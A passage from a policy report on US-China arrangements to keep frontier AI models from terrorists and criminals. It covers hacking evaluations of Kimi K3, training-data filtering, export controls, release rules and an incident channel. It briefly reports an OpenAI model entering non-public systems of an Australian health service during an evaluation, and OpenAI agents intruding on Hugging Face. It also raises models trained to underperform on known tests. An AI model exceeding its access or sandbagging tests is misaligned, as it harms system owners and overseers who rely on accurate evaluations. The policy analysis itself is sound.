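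One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model is told about a flaw, tries to turn it into an attack, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 produced no full exploits because it never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

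The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts.

One success in ten is too little data for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Attackers can also try more than once. If the rate is 10 per cent, 22 independent attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, defenders might notice the first few attempts.

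For someone without special access, the practical gap between K3 and the closed American models was smaller than the measured one. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. K3's safeguards were on, and they did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. K3's overall cyber score is also uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

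Nobody had yet retrained K3 for hacking, which became possible once the weights were published, so the results are better read as a minimum for what a capable group could get from the model. The model may also be hard for its users to control. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Moonshot warns in its release notes of unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. A criminal running a private copy may not set such limits, so an attack could spread well beyond its target.

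### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October Moonshot deliberately weakened a model's hacking ability before publishing it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the late stage in which developers refine a model, often by rewarding it for completing tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot saw the model's ability to exploit flaws rise steadily as post-training increased. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the tasks, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

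Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the release version solved 81 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives K3's score as 33 per cent. Without filtering, the extra training would have added 57.5 points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

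An attacker could make up much of that difference by trying again. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the unfiltered model would succeed on about 54 per cent of attempts and the filtered one on about 42 per cent. Four or five attempts with the filtered model would then match three with the unfiltered one. In practice, the remaining tasks are probably harder than average, and extra attempts may not help much with those.

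The experiment shows that removing obvious security material late in training does not remove much hacking skill. Finding flaws depends largely on understanding code, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep. The experiment does not show what filtering from the beginning of training could do, since K3.1 Pro started with everything K3 had already learned.

Filtering is more promising for biology, where dangerous help depends more on specific facts. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and other organisations trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) without text relevant to biological weapons. Further training on such text for 10,000 steps did not give the models the missing knowledge, and filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects. They could still use dangerous information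 if someone supplied it in the request, for example through a search tool. They were also hundreds of times smaller than K3, so the result may not hold for a frontier model.

Moonshot combined the filtering with a rule for when to publish. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would advance the overall frontier of hacking ability. Maier adds that Moonshot ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

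This is one of the few release rules that a developer of open-weight models has stated and supported with figures. But it compares a model whose safeguards anyone can remove with hosted models whose safeguards are active. It also sets no upper limit on capability, so if closed models become able to disable a power grid, the rule would allow a developer to release an open-weight model with the same ability a few months later.

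### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of AI tools that look for software vulnerabilities. Explaining the draft, a commerce ministry spokesperson warned that such technology could harm both China and humanity if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it, which is very close to the American argument for nonproliferation.

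Large models are covered as well. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, sets out the criteria. A model falls under the restrictions if it meets any one of these:

- its training took at least 10^26 calculations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models

China restricts models trained on what it classes as "important data", whatever their size, and bars those trained on "core data" from leaving the country, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

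The exemptions remove most of the controls' effect on publication. The controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but 荣 expects their published versions to be exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the threshold and is not exempt, because Baidu keeps its weights private. Hosted access is also outside the controls, according to Xinhua's report of the ministry's briefing. A company needs a licence to open-source a listed technology for the first time, but the ministry promises to issue it automatically, almost as soon as the company files.

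For now, the draft works as a notification system. Exporters have had to register since 16 October, pending the final list. According to Stan, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to open-source their technology and license it overseas. The draft did not deter Moonshot, which announced about a week later that it would publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November.

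The controls restrict foreign buyers of Chinese companies and technology much more. 荣 connects the controls with Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. American chip controls have the same mix of aims.

The draft could still help nonproliferation. It would give Beijing a register of coming releases and a legal definition of the models that matter, and officials could later make the automatic licence depend on a safety test. They have at least considered going further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in July the authorities discussed limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. China and the United States have also written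 similar rules without negotiating. Like the draft, the abandoned American AI Diffusion Rule used 10^26 calculations as its threshold for controlling closed weights and exempted published ones.

### American proposals and Western publishers

American proposals mostly concern who may use Chinese models. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, which critics feared would make downloading a DeepSeek model a crime. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced that June, would keep federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries. Governments have good reasons to keep foreign software out of their agencies, such as hidden flaws or biased answers. But neither bill would keep a model from a terrorist, who can download it in another country or ignore the ban.

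Sanctions on developers act closer to the source, because they could make a company reconsider its next release. The House bill on distillation, for example, would authorise them against companies that copy American models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's objection. Sanctions for distillation would also punish copying whether or not the resulting model was dangerous to publish, and they would not stop a developer that had copied nothing from publishing a more dangerous model.

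The US government has been reluctant to restrict American companies' open-weight models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify limits and recommended monitoring the risks. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to publish weights, partly so that the rest of the world would build on American models. If American diplomats asked China to restrict open-weight models, they would be asking for limits that their own government has declined to impose.

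The leading Western publishers of model weights differ in their approach, and some have changed position. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were good for Meta and safer for the world, but wrote a year later that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. OpenAI, which had kept its main language models closed since 2019, published two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025. It first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its own threshold for high risk. The French company Mistral publishes many of its models and presents them as a way for Europe to stay independent.

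OpenAI's staff also include some of the sharpest critics of open weights. Scientific American quotes Dean W. Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, as arguing that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". OpenAI sells hosted access, so free competitors cost it money, but a developer that gives its models away does still have to find another way to pay for the next training run.

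### The case for openness

Published weights let people study a model in ways that hosted access does not. University researchers can look inside the model, alter it and repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Much safety research depends on this access. Researchers working on open models discovered that a model's tendency to refuse requests can be found and removed, which showed developers how fragile their safeguards were.

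Publication also makes it harder for a few companies to control prices and access. When demand for K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days. Publishing the weights let other businesses run the model on their own chips. For a Chinese developer short of chips, this is one of the few ways to reach many customers.

Poorer states benefit most from published weights. A government that cannot afford to train a model can adapt a free one to its languages, keep its citizens' records at home and be sure that no foreign official will switch the service off. The June shutdown made this last advantage clear even to rich allies. A health ministry in a poor country has less influence in Washington than the European Commission, and it would wait longer for access.

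Moonshot argues that open models also help with defence, because organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Defenders can use them without waiting for a company to approve their account or running into a refusal. During an attack, an emergency team has no time to show that its questions are legitimate before a hosted model will answer them. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, used open-weight models to fend off the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July.

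These arguments are strong enough that publication should remain the normal practice. They are weakest for the few capabilities that defenders have little use for and cannot quickly protect against, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. For hacking, the main disagreement is about timing. If defenders get a model some months before attackers do, releasing it widely afterwards may well improve security. If both get it on the same day, attackers need to find only one flaw that defenders have not yet repaired.

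### What the producer states could agree

The United States and China could agree on four kinds of release rule.

| Rule | How a defector would gain | How that would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | By launching sooner, or by submitting a weak version and publishing a stronger one | The published file does not match the tested one, or scores higher when others test it |
| Shared danger threshold | By offering a more capable model than its rivals may publish | The other country's private tests put the model over the line |
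| Filtered training data | By saving the cost of filtering and keeping skills that customers want | The model knows things it should not, though this is weak proof of what was in the data |
| Delayed publication | By winning users while rivals wait | The file appears online early, where everyone can see the date |

Cheating would be easier to notice here than in most arms control, since anyone can download and test the published weights. But by then, the actors the rules are meant to exclude could have downloaded them too. A developer could also pass weights privately to a favoured customer or a friendly government, and these rules provide no way to detect that.

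Testing before release is the easiest place to start because it has already happened. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after offering hosted access, and left about the same interval for K3.1 Pro. The British and American institutes produced their first results on K3 within seven days. A guaranteed month between hosted access and publication would allow more thorough tests at little commercial cost. The institute in the developer's country could examine the weights, including a version retrained to be dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The other country's institute could test the model through hosted access. The developer would register a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, so that anyone could check that the published model was the one tested.

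Testing a model achieves little unless both governments know which result should stop its release. The thresholds in China's draft are easy to measure but are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size limit, and better training methods will give ever smaller models dangerous skills. A threshold based on what a model can do would be harder to negotiate but would last longer. For pathogens, that threshold should stay fixed even when closed models improve. For hacking, the two governments could adopt a stricter version of Moonshot's rule and compare what an open model can do once its safeguards are removed with what other publicly available models can already do. Either government might suspect the other of training models to do badly on known tests, so each would need to keep some of its test questions secret.

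Filtering is worth requiring for biology, preferably from the start of training. For hacking, a promise to filter would be hard to check and would achieve little, judging by K3.1 Pro. A model might be able to break into networks because its developer kept the security data or because it was good at programming, and the published weights would not show which. A thief could also still steal an unfiltered version that the developer keeps for itself.

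A delay gives defenders time without permanently depriving anyone of the model. Under the earlier formula, with τ at 6 months, a lead of four and a half months protects about 53 per cent of systems, and three more months would raise that to 71 per cent. In the meantime, customers could use the hosted version with safeguards. A company as short of chips as Moonshot would struggle to serve them all, so the agreement should let it license other hosts that check their users. The delay would be much less useful if emergency teams and software makers did not get the model at the start.

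A delay creates the strongest temptation to defect, because whoever releases first wins customers from rivals who wait. Companies in third countries could also exploit a delay, though none currently matches the best Chinese open-weight models. A short delay that applied only above the danger threshold would not affect most releases and would reduce the reward for cheating.

A reasonable first agreement would therefore require a month of testing for the most capable models, an absolute limit on the help they can give with pathogens, and a delay of about three months for models that exceed a set threshold for hacking ability. Chinese companies would bear most of the burden, since they publish the strongest weights while their American competitors already keep theirs private. Beijing would have little reason to accept these terms unless Washington applied them to American publishers as well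 and offered something in exchange.

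## Reaching an understanding between the United States and China

Rules on publishing model weights, preventing theft and providing hosted access work only if both the United States and China adopt them, because a terrorist can use whichever country's model is easier to get. An AI-assisted pandemic or a collapse of the payment system would hurt both Americans and Chinese, but this shared interest does not guarantee that their governments will act.

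### A game of guarding models

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how that can happen. The United States and China each decide whether to guard their models by securing weights, checking users and being careful about what they publish. Guarding lowers a country's payoff by 10. A leak to a terrorist group lowers each country's payoff by 100, whichever country the model came from. The probability of a leak is 0.1 if both countries guard, 0.5 if only one does and 0.55 if neither does. Guarding by one country alone reduces the risk only slightly because thieves can target the other.

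A country's expected cost is 100 times the probability of a leak, plus 10 if it guards:

| | Rival guards | Rival does not guard |
|---|---|---|
| Country guards | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Country does not guard | 50 | 55 |

A country that stops guarding while its rival guards raises its own losses from 20 to 50, and one that starts guarding while its rival does not raises them from 55 to 60. The situation is therefore stable when both countries guard and also when neither does, since neither gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, neither country here wants to cheat a careful rival, but each needs some assurance that its rival is careful.

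How much assurance each country needs that its rival will guard depends on the cost of guarding. If p is the probability that the rival guards, guarding costs 60 − 40p on average and not guarding costs 55 − 5p. Guarding costs less on average once p exceeds one in seven, or about 14 per cent.

Rivalry can undermine even this. Suppose a government counts each unit of cost to its rival as a gain of w units for itself. If it stops guarding while the rival continues, its own cost rises by 30, from 20 to 50, and the rival's rises by 40, from 20 to 60. It therefore stops guarding if 40w is more than 30, that is, if w is above 0.75. At w = 1, the government cares only about its position relative to its rival. A leak hurts both countries equally and doesn't change that position, so the only effect that matters to the government is the money it saves by not guarding.

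In September 2026 Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A government that took this literally would have a w close to 1.

More expensive measures need more trust and tolerate less rivalry:

| Cost of guarding | Confidence needed that the rival guards | Value of w above which guarding stops |
|---|---|---|
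| 5 | Almost none | 0.88 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 43% | 0.50 |
| 30 | 71% | 0.25 |

Checking the identity of users who ask about pathogens costs companies little, so it belongs near the top of the table. A three-month delay in publishing model weights belongs near the bottom, because a Chinese developer could lose many of its customers as a result. The two countries have good reason to begin with the measures that burden companies least.

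A government also has to believe that a leak would hurt it. With the burden of guarding set at 10, a country that expected to lose less than 25 from a leak would not guard even if its rival did. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first suspected Anthropic's claims about Mythos were hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that American companies would keep powerful hacking tools to themselves while Chinese telecom and logistics networks remained exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse.

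### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) explain in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI risks then stopped for about two years.

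The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is the clearest official statement of a shared nonproliferation aim, though only the US government made it. Four days after the summit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) includes nothing about non-state actors or a protocol.

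Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. In September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York, where American officials proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism during that month's trade talks.

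Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has three sentences on AI, under which the governments would establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's version, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has almost the same wording but calls the technology "super intelligence" and puts the exchange "by November". The lines on the dialogue and the channel do not mention non-state actors in either version, although they were the subject of the protocol that Bessent had announced in May.

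*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that the arrangement also has no means of enforcement or verification.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described a fuller agenda, in which he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. China had not publicly listed either subject. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should follow an alert.

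Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump opposed global AI regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's position does not exclude a bilateral arrangement. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Trump named super intelligence as an area for closer cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

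Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account includes only Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control. An agreement about military decisions would not prevent terrorists from obtaining AI models.

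| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same dialogue and channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in major military decisions | A call for coordination on AI security risks and for human control |

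Only the September outcome appears in both governments' statements, so it is the only one that a third country should treat as agreed.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's account mentions no round of talks. Bessent's comments to CNBC the next day, as AsiaOne reports them, do not show whether one was held. Officials could have met without publicity. The leaders' next chance to clarify the arrangement is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

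### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

The most relevant detailed proposals come from the Brookings essays on non-state actors. The essays grew out of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019. In his essay, Kyle Chan proposes common limits on what models may output, shared information about people who try to misuse models, and emergency hotlines.

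A warning about a user could include examples of the requests and answers, the pattern of behaviour, the likely aim and who may be responsible. Chan thinks even limited details would help companies recognise similar attempts. The hotlines would let the governments find out who was behind an attack before either retaliated. Regular exchanges in quiet periods would keep the hotlines working.

Chan notes that the two countries have shared limited information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before. Drugs are the most encouraging example. China said in its September list that the two countries' police jointly solved several cases involving new synthetic drugs and their ingredients and caught dozens of suspects. China also added export controls on two more ingredients of the opioid fentanyl, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). So the two governments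 can already cooperate against criminals and restrict a dangerous export during a trade dispute. But Washington had imposed tariffs over fentanyl, which gave Beijing an additional reason to help.

The Chinese contributors support cooperation on certain conditions. Qi Haotian proposes small, separate steps, each dealing with a specific danger, such as AI-enabled intrusions into hospitals or help with designing pathogens, so that a dispute over one would not end the rest. The steps must also leave room for economic development. Zheng Lefeng adds that cooperation should aim to restrict third parties' access to dangerous capabilities, and that neither country should try to hold back the other's AI.

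Other Chinese experts set similar limits. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supports exchanges on incidents and testing methods but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington alone defines. Cai also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua centre that helps run the dialogue, considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests joint or parallel exercises on specific risks.

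Shared limits on biological outputs meet these conditions fairly easily, because they apply equally to both countries and affect few legitimate users. A limit on publishing weights is much harder to fit to these conditions. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use the talks to press China on open models, because Beijing would see this as a disguised attempt to make its companies less competitive. They want the two governments to exchange technical methods, each for its own reasons, without bargaining. Release restrictions might follow once trust has grown.

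Their advice suits the next few meetings but could cause long delays later. If the lead over open-weight models is only three to seven months, a model that helps people design pathogens could be free to download before the governments have built enough trust to discuss it. The governments could discuss that one danger early without raising open models in general, starting with how each country's testers would recognise it.

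Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, supports Chan's ideas but doubts that they are enough. He points out that computers and biology laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that help inspectors in nuclear arms control. He argues that cooperation is likely to stop illicit work only if the major powers share a purpose, which would require a settlement between China and Taiwan. This may be true of the most ambitious plans, but American and Chinese police made arrests in drug cases while Taiwan's future was unresolved.

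### One incident, from warning to reply

The incident channel would have to handle cases like this hypothetical one. An extortion gang buys access to an American model through a reseller and uses it to break into the control systems of electricity companies in southern China, sending the attack through rented servers in Virginia. Engineers in Guangzhou see American computers probing a Chinese power grid, and some suspect the American government.

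The company that hosts the model is the first to notice the attack, when it sees hundreds of accounts working on the same foreign control systems. It closes the accounts and calls officials in Washington, who have to decide whether the attack is serious enough to report to Beijing. They have no published threshold and may be reluctant to embarrass an American company over a failed attack.

If they decide to report it, they should keep the first message short. They would give the time of the attack and the kind of target, state that the American government was not responsible, and confirm that the host had closed the accounts. They should also include facts that Chinese engineers can check for themselves, such as the servers' addresses and digital fingerprints of the malicious files. They would also ask Chinese hosts to look for the same payment details, since the gang may switch to a Chinese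 model next.

Beijing could first confirm receipt and say whether the attack was continuing. A day later, it might add that a Chinese host had found and closed three related accounts. If the gang had already downloaded an open-weight model, there would be no accounts to close, and the warning would help only defenders.

American officials would worry about revealing how they found out. If an intelligence agency had been watching the gang's servers, the details could expose its methods. Describing the software flaw the gang exploited might also give Chinese state hackers a way into American power companies that had not yet fixed it. The host would worry about lawsuits and showing Chinese customers how its monitoring works.

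Chinese officials would not want to confirm which companies the gang had broken into, because the answer would also show American military planners where the grid is weak. Searching for the accounts could reveal how closely Beijing monitors its own AI companies. The officials might also suspect that the warning was a cover story for an American operation. A denial alone would do little to reassure them, so the message needs facts they can check.

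Warnings also need to be sent quickly. One attacker in Anthropic's reports took about three hours to get from a stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems. A warning that waits a day for approval would come too late to prevent that kind of damage, but it could still prevent retaliation against the wrong country. Both governments should therefore authorise duty officers to send the first message without a minister's approval.

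An AI model can enter a foreign network without anyone intending an attack. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, warns that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. If a government quickly reported its own companies' accidents, it would be embarrassed, but its later denials would be more believable.

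The channel also needs somebody to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. A harmless monthly test message would make answering more routine, so a refusal in a real crisis would stand out. Treasury and trade officials, who have led the talks so far, would need cyber and AI specialists on duty with them.

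### Signals a rival can believe

Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. In the guarding game, such steps work by raising p, each government's estimate of the probability that the other guards its models. They raise p less if a government that did not guard its models would have taken the same steps.

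Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Beijing guards its models, which is below the 14 per cent it needs. Beijing then signs a joint statement that a careful government would sign 95 per cent of the time and a careless one 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, Washington's estimate rises only to

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 10.5 per cent

If Beijing instead does something that a careful government would do 80 per cent of the time and a careless one 20 per cent, the estimate rises to 31 per cent. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why another summit declaration about human control would change few minds.

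China could send a stronger signal by making its promised automatic licence for first open-source releases depend on a safety test. Its companies would lose time and perhaps customers, and the rest of the world would notice a delayed release. A government with no interest in safety would have little reason to accept those losses.

The United States could report flaws that its models find in Chinese-made software to the companies that make it. Anthropic included no Chinese institution in its Mythos programme and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Technology analyst Paul Triolo, writing for DigiChina, suggests that Washington consider including China in some defensive uses, though MacCarthy and Schonander cite his view that access to the model has become "politically radioactive". Washington could report flaws without giving China access to the model. It would be giving up flaws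 that American spies could have used, and Chinese engineers could confirm that each one was real.

Companies' promises are harder for a foreign government to interpret. ABC News reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown and that OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. Beijing cannot see how much training either company does in private. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt that the restraint will last.

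### Distrust, and the fear that talks help Beijing

Some American politicians think talking to China is itself a mistake. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that China may not be a trustworthy partner and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The disagreement does not follow party lines, since Republican James Lankford supported the talks and Democrat Andy Kim, a former diplomat, was open to them but wanted more detail.

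The danger of theft depends on what the experts discuss. Explaining how to test whether a model can help with a virus does not reveal how to train a better model. The exact test questions are more sensitive, but American officials can keep those secret and share only methods and results.

A subtler worry is that Washington will tolerate harmful Chinese behaviour to protect the talks. Trump suggested that the Commerce Department may have moved slowly against Megaspeed to avoid a rupture, which makes this plausible. But the department announced new chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Neither these restrictions nor the spying allegations that had led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign stopped the meeting. So far the governments have talked and competed at the same time, though neither has had to give up anything important for the talks.

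Officials and commentators in each country also tend to treat the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent said in May that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected further American controls whatever happened at the talks. Negotiators who believe their position will improve with time will see little reason to make concessions now.

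Sceptics are right that talks would be worthless if Beijing welcomed American losses enough to accept heavy losses of its own. The evidence suggests it does not, at least where non-state actors are concerned. The Chinese commerce ministry justified its draft export controls by citing the danger of malicious code reaching non-state actors, and Lee describes real concern about cyberattacks. But China's leaders also see AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, according to Lee, so they are likely to support guardrails only where these do not slow their own companies much.

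### Chip controls and the trade talks

American chip controls give Beijing a reason to doubt that stopping terrorists is Washington's only aim. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the controls out of the AI talks. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls but considers them compatible with cooperation on AI safety. They also oppose a deal in which Washington sells better chips and Beijing restricts open models in return.

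Such a deal would also shorten the lead time that the restriction was meant to protect, because better chips would help Chinese developers catch up sooner. Beijing may not value the offer highly either, since Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s. Washington could instead offer something that makes both countries safer, such as sharing reports of software flaws or applying the same release rules to American publishers.

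So far the two governments have discussed AI alongside trade. Their first exchange on AI under this administration was part of a round of trade talks, which provided senior officials and a regular schedule. But a tariff dispute could end the AI talks too, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A separate agreement to keep the incident channel open whatever happens to the truce would require no trade concessions from either government.

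### State hackers and proxies

Some of the most capable attackers work for the governments that would have to cooperate. The group that used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations in 2025 had Chinese state support, according to Anthropic. If an American company reported such a group through the channel, Beijing would probably deny involvement, and the hackers would learn that someone had noticed them.

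No realistic agreement will stop the two countries from spying on each other. The channel should therefore concentrate on criminals, terrorists, accidents and attacks that could kill people, and leave ordinary espionage to counter-intelligence agencies. But an American investigator may not know at first whether an intruder is a criminal or a Chinese official, and some hackers work for a government and steal money on the side. The governments could agree that sending a report is not an accusation against the recipient, and that the recipient must stop the activity but need not explain who was behind it.

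An earlier promise between the two countries gives some idea of what to expect. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies then saw fewer Chinese intrusions, though a reorganisation of the Chinese military may explain part of the decline. The promise did not last, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

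A government can publicly oppose terrorism while arming a proxy militia with AI tools. Qi's essay warns that people, models and online services move easily between states and non-state groups. The simplest remedy is a promise not to give restricted models, or help using them, to any armed group outside a state's forces. Nuclear powers made a similar promise about bombs. This promise would be harder to sign but more meaningful because Washington and Beijing would both have to apply it to groups they consider friends.

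### Disagreement over rogue states

China has close ties with governments that Washington calls rogue states. It has a defence treaty with North Korea, has long been the main buyer of Iranian oil and is friendly with Cuba, the other country on the State Department's list. In Beijing's view, the United States, which went to war with Iran in February 2026, has little standing to decide which governments respect international rules.

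Even so, the United States and China have agreed that certain other countries should not have nuclear weapons. China's September list records that Trump and Xi agreed Iran should honour its commitment not to develop them. The White House's account of the May summit recorded a "shared goal" of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, according to Commersant's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products*. A statement on AI could likewise say, without calling anyone a rogue, that neither country will help any government acquire a capability it lacks for attacks on hospitals or for biological weapons.

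The existing legal basis is stronger for North Korea than for Iran. China voted for a series of UN sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, so negotiators could ask it to treat AI tools for hacking banks or designing weapons as something those sanctions should prevent. But Beijing has enforced the sanctions unevenly. China rejects the UN sanctions on Iran that Britain, France and Germany brought back in September 2025, so Washington would have to rely on a narrower promise, such as one not to help Iran with AI for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

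The countries disagree about some non-state actors too. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists, saying there was no credible evidence that it still existed. China still treats it as a serious threat. If the shared warnings covered anyone that either government called a terrorist, Beijing could use them to get information about Uyghur activists abroad. The safer starting point is the UN Security Council's list of people and groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, which neither country drew up alone. Warnings about anyone else should require evidence that the person tried to build a weapon or attack essential services.

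Even under a rule based on conduct, any government can download the Chinese models already in circulation, and Beijing is unlikely to punish Russia or Iran for using them. An understanding with China could keep the next dangerous model from terrorists and some governments, but the United States and its allies would have to prepare their own defences against the states that China chooses to protect.

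## Bringing in the rest of the world

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the companies that make frontier models, but not most of the places where people use them. The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia host data centres, smuggled chips can pass through ports such as Singapore, and gangs run online fraud from guarded compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar. If a Chinese company found one of those gangs using its model to attack hospitals, the company could close the account, but only the local police could arrest its members.

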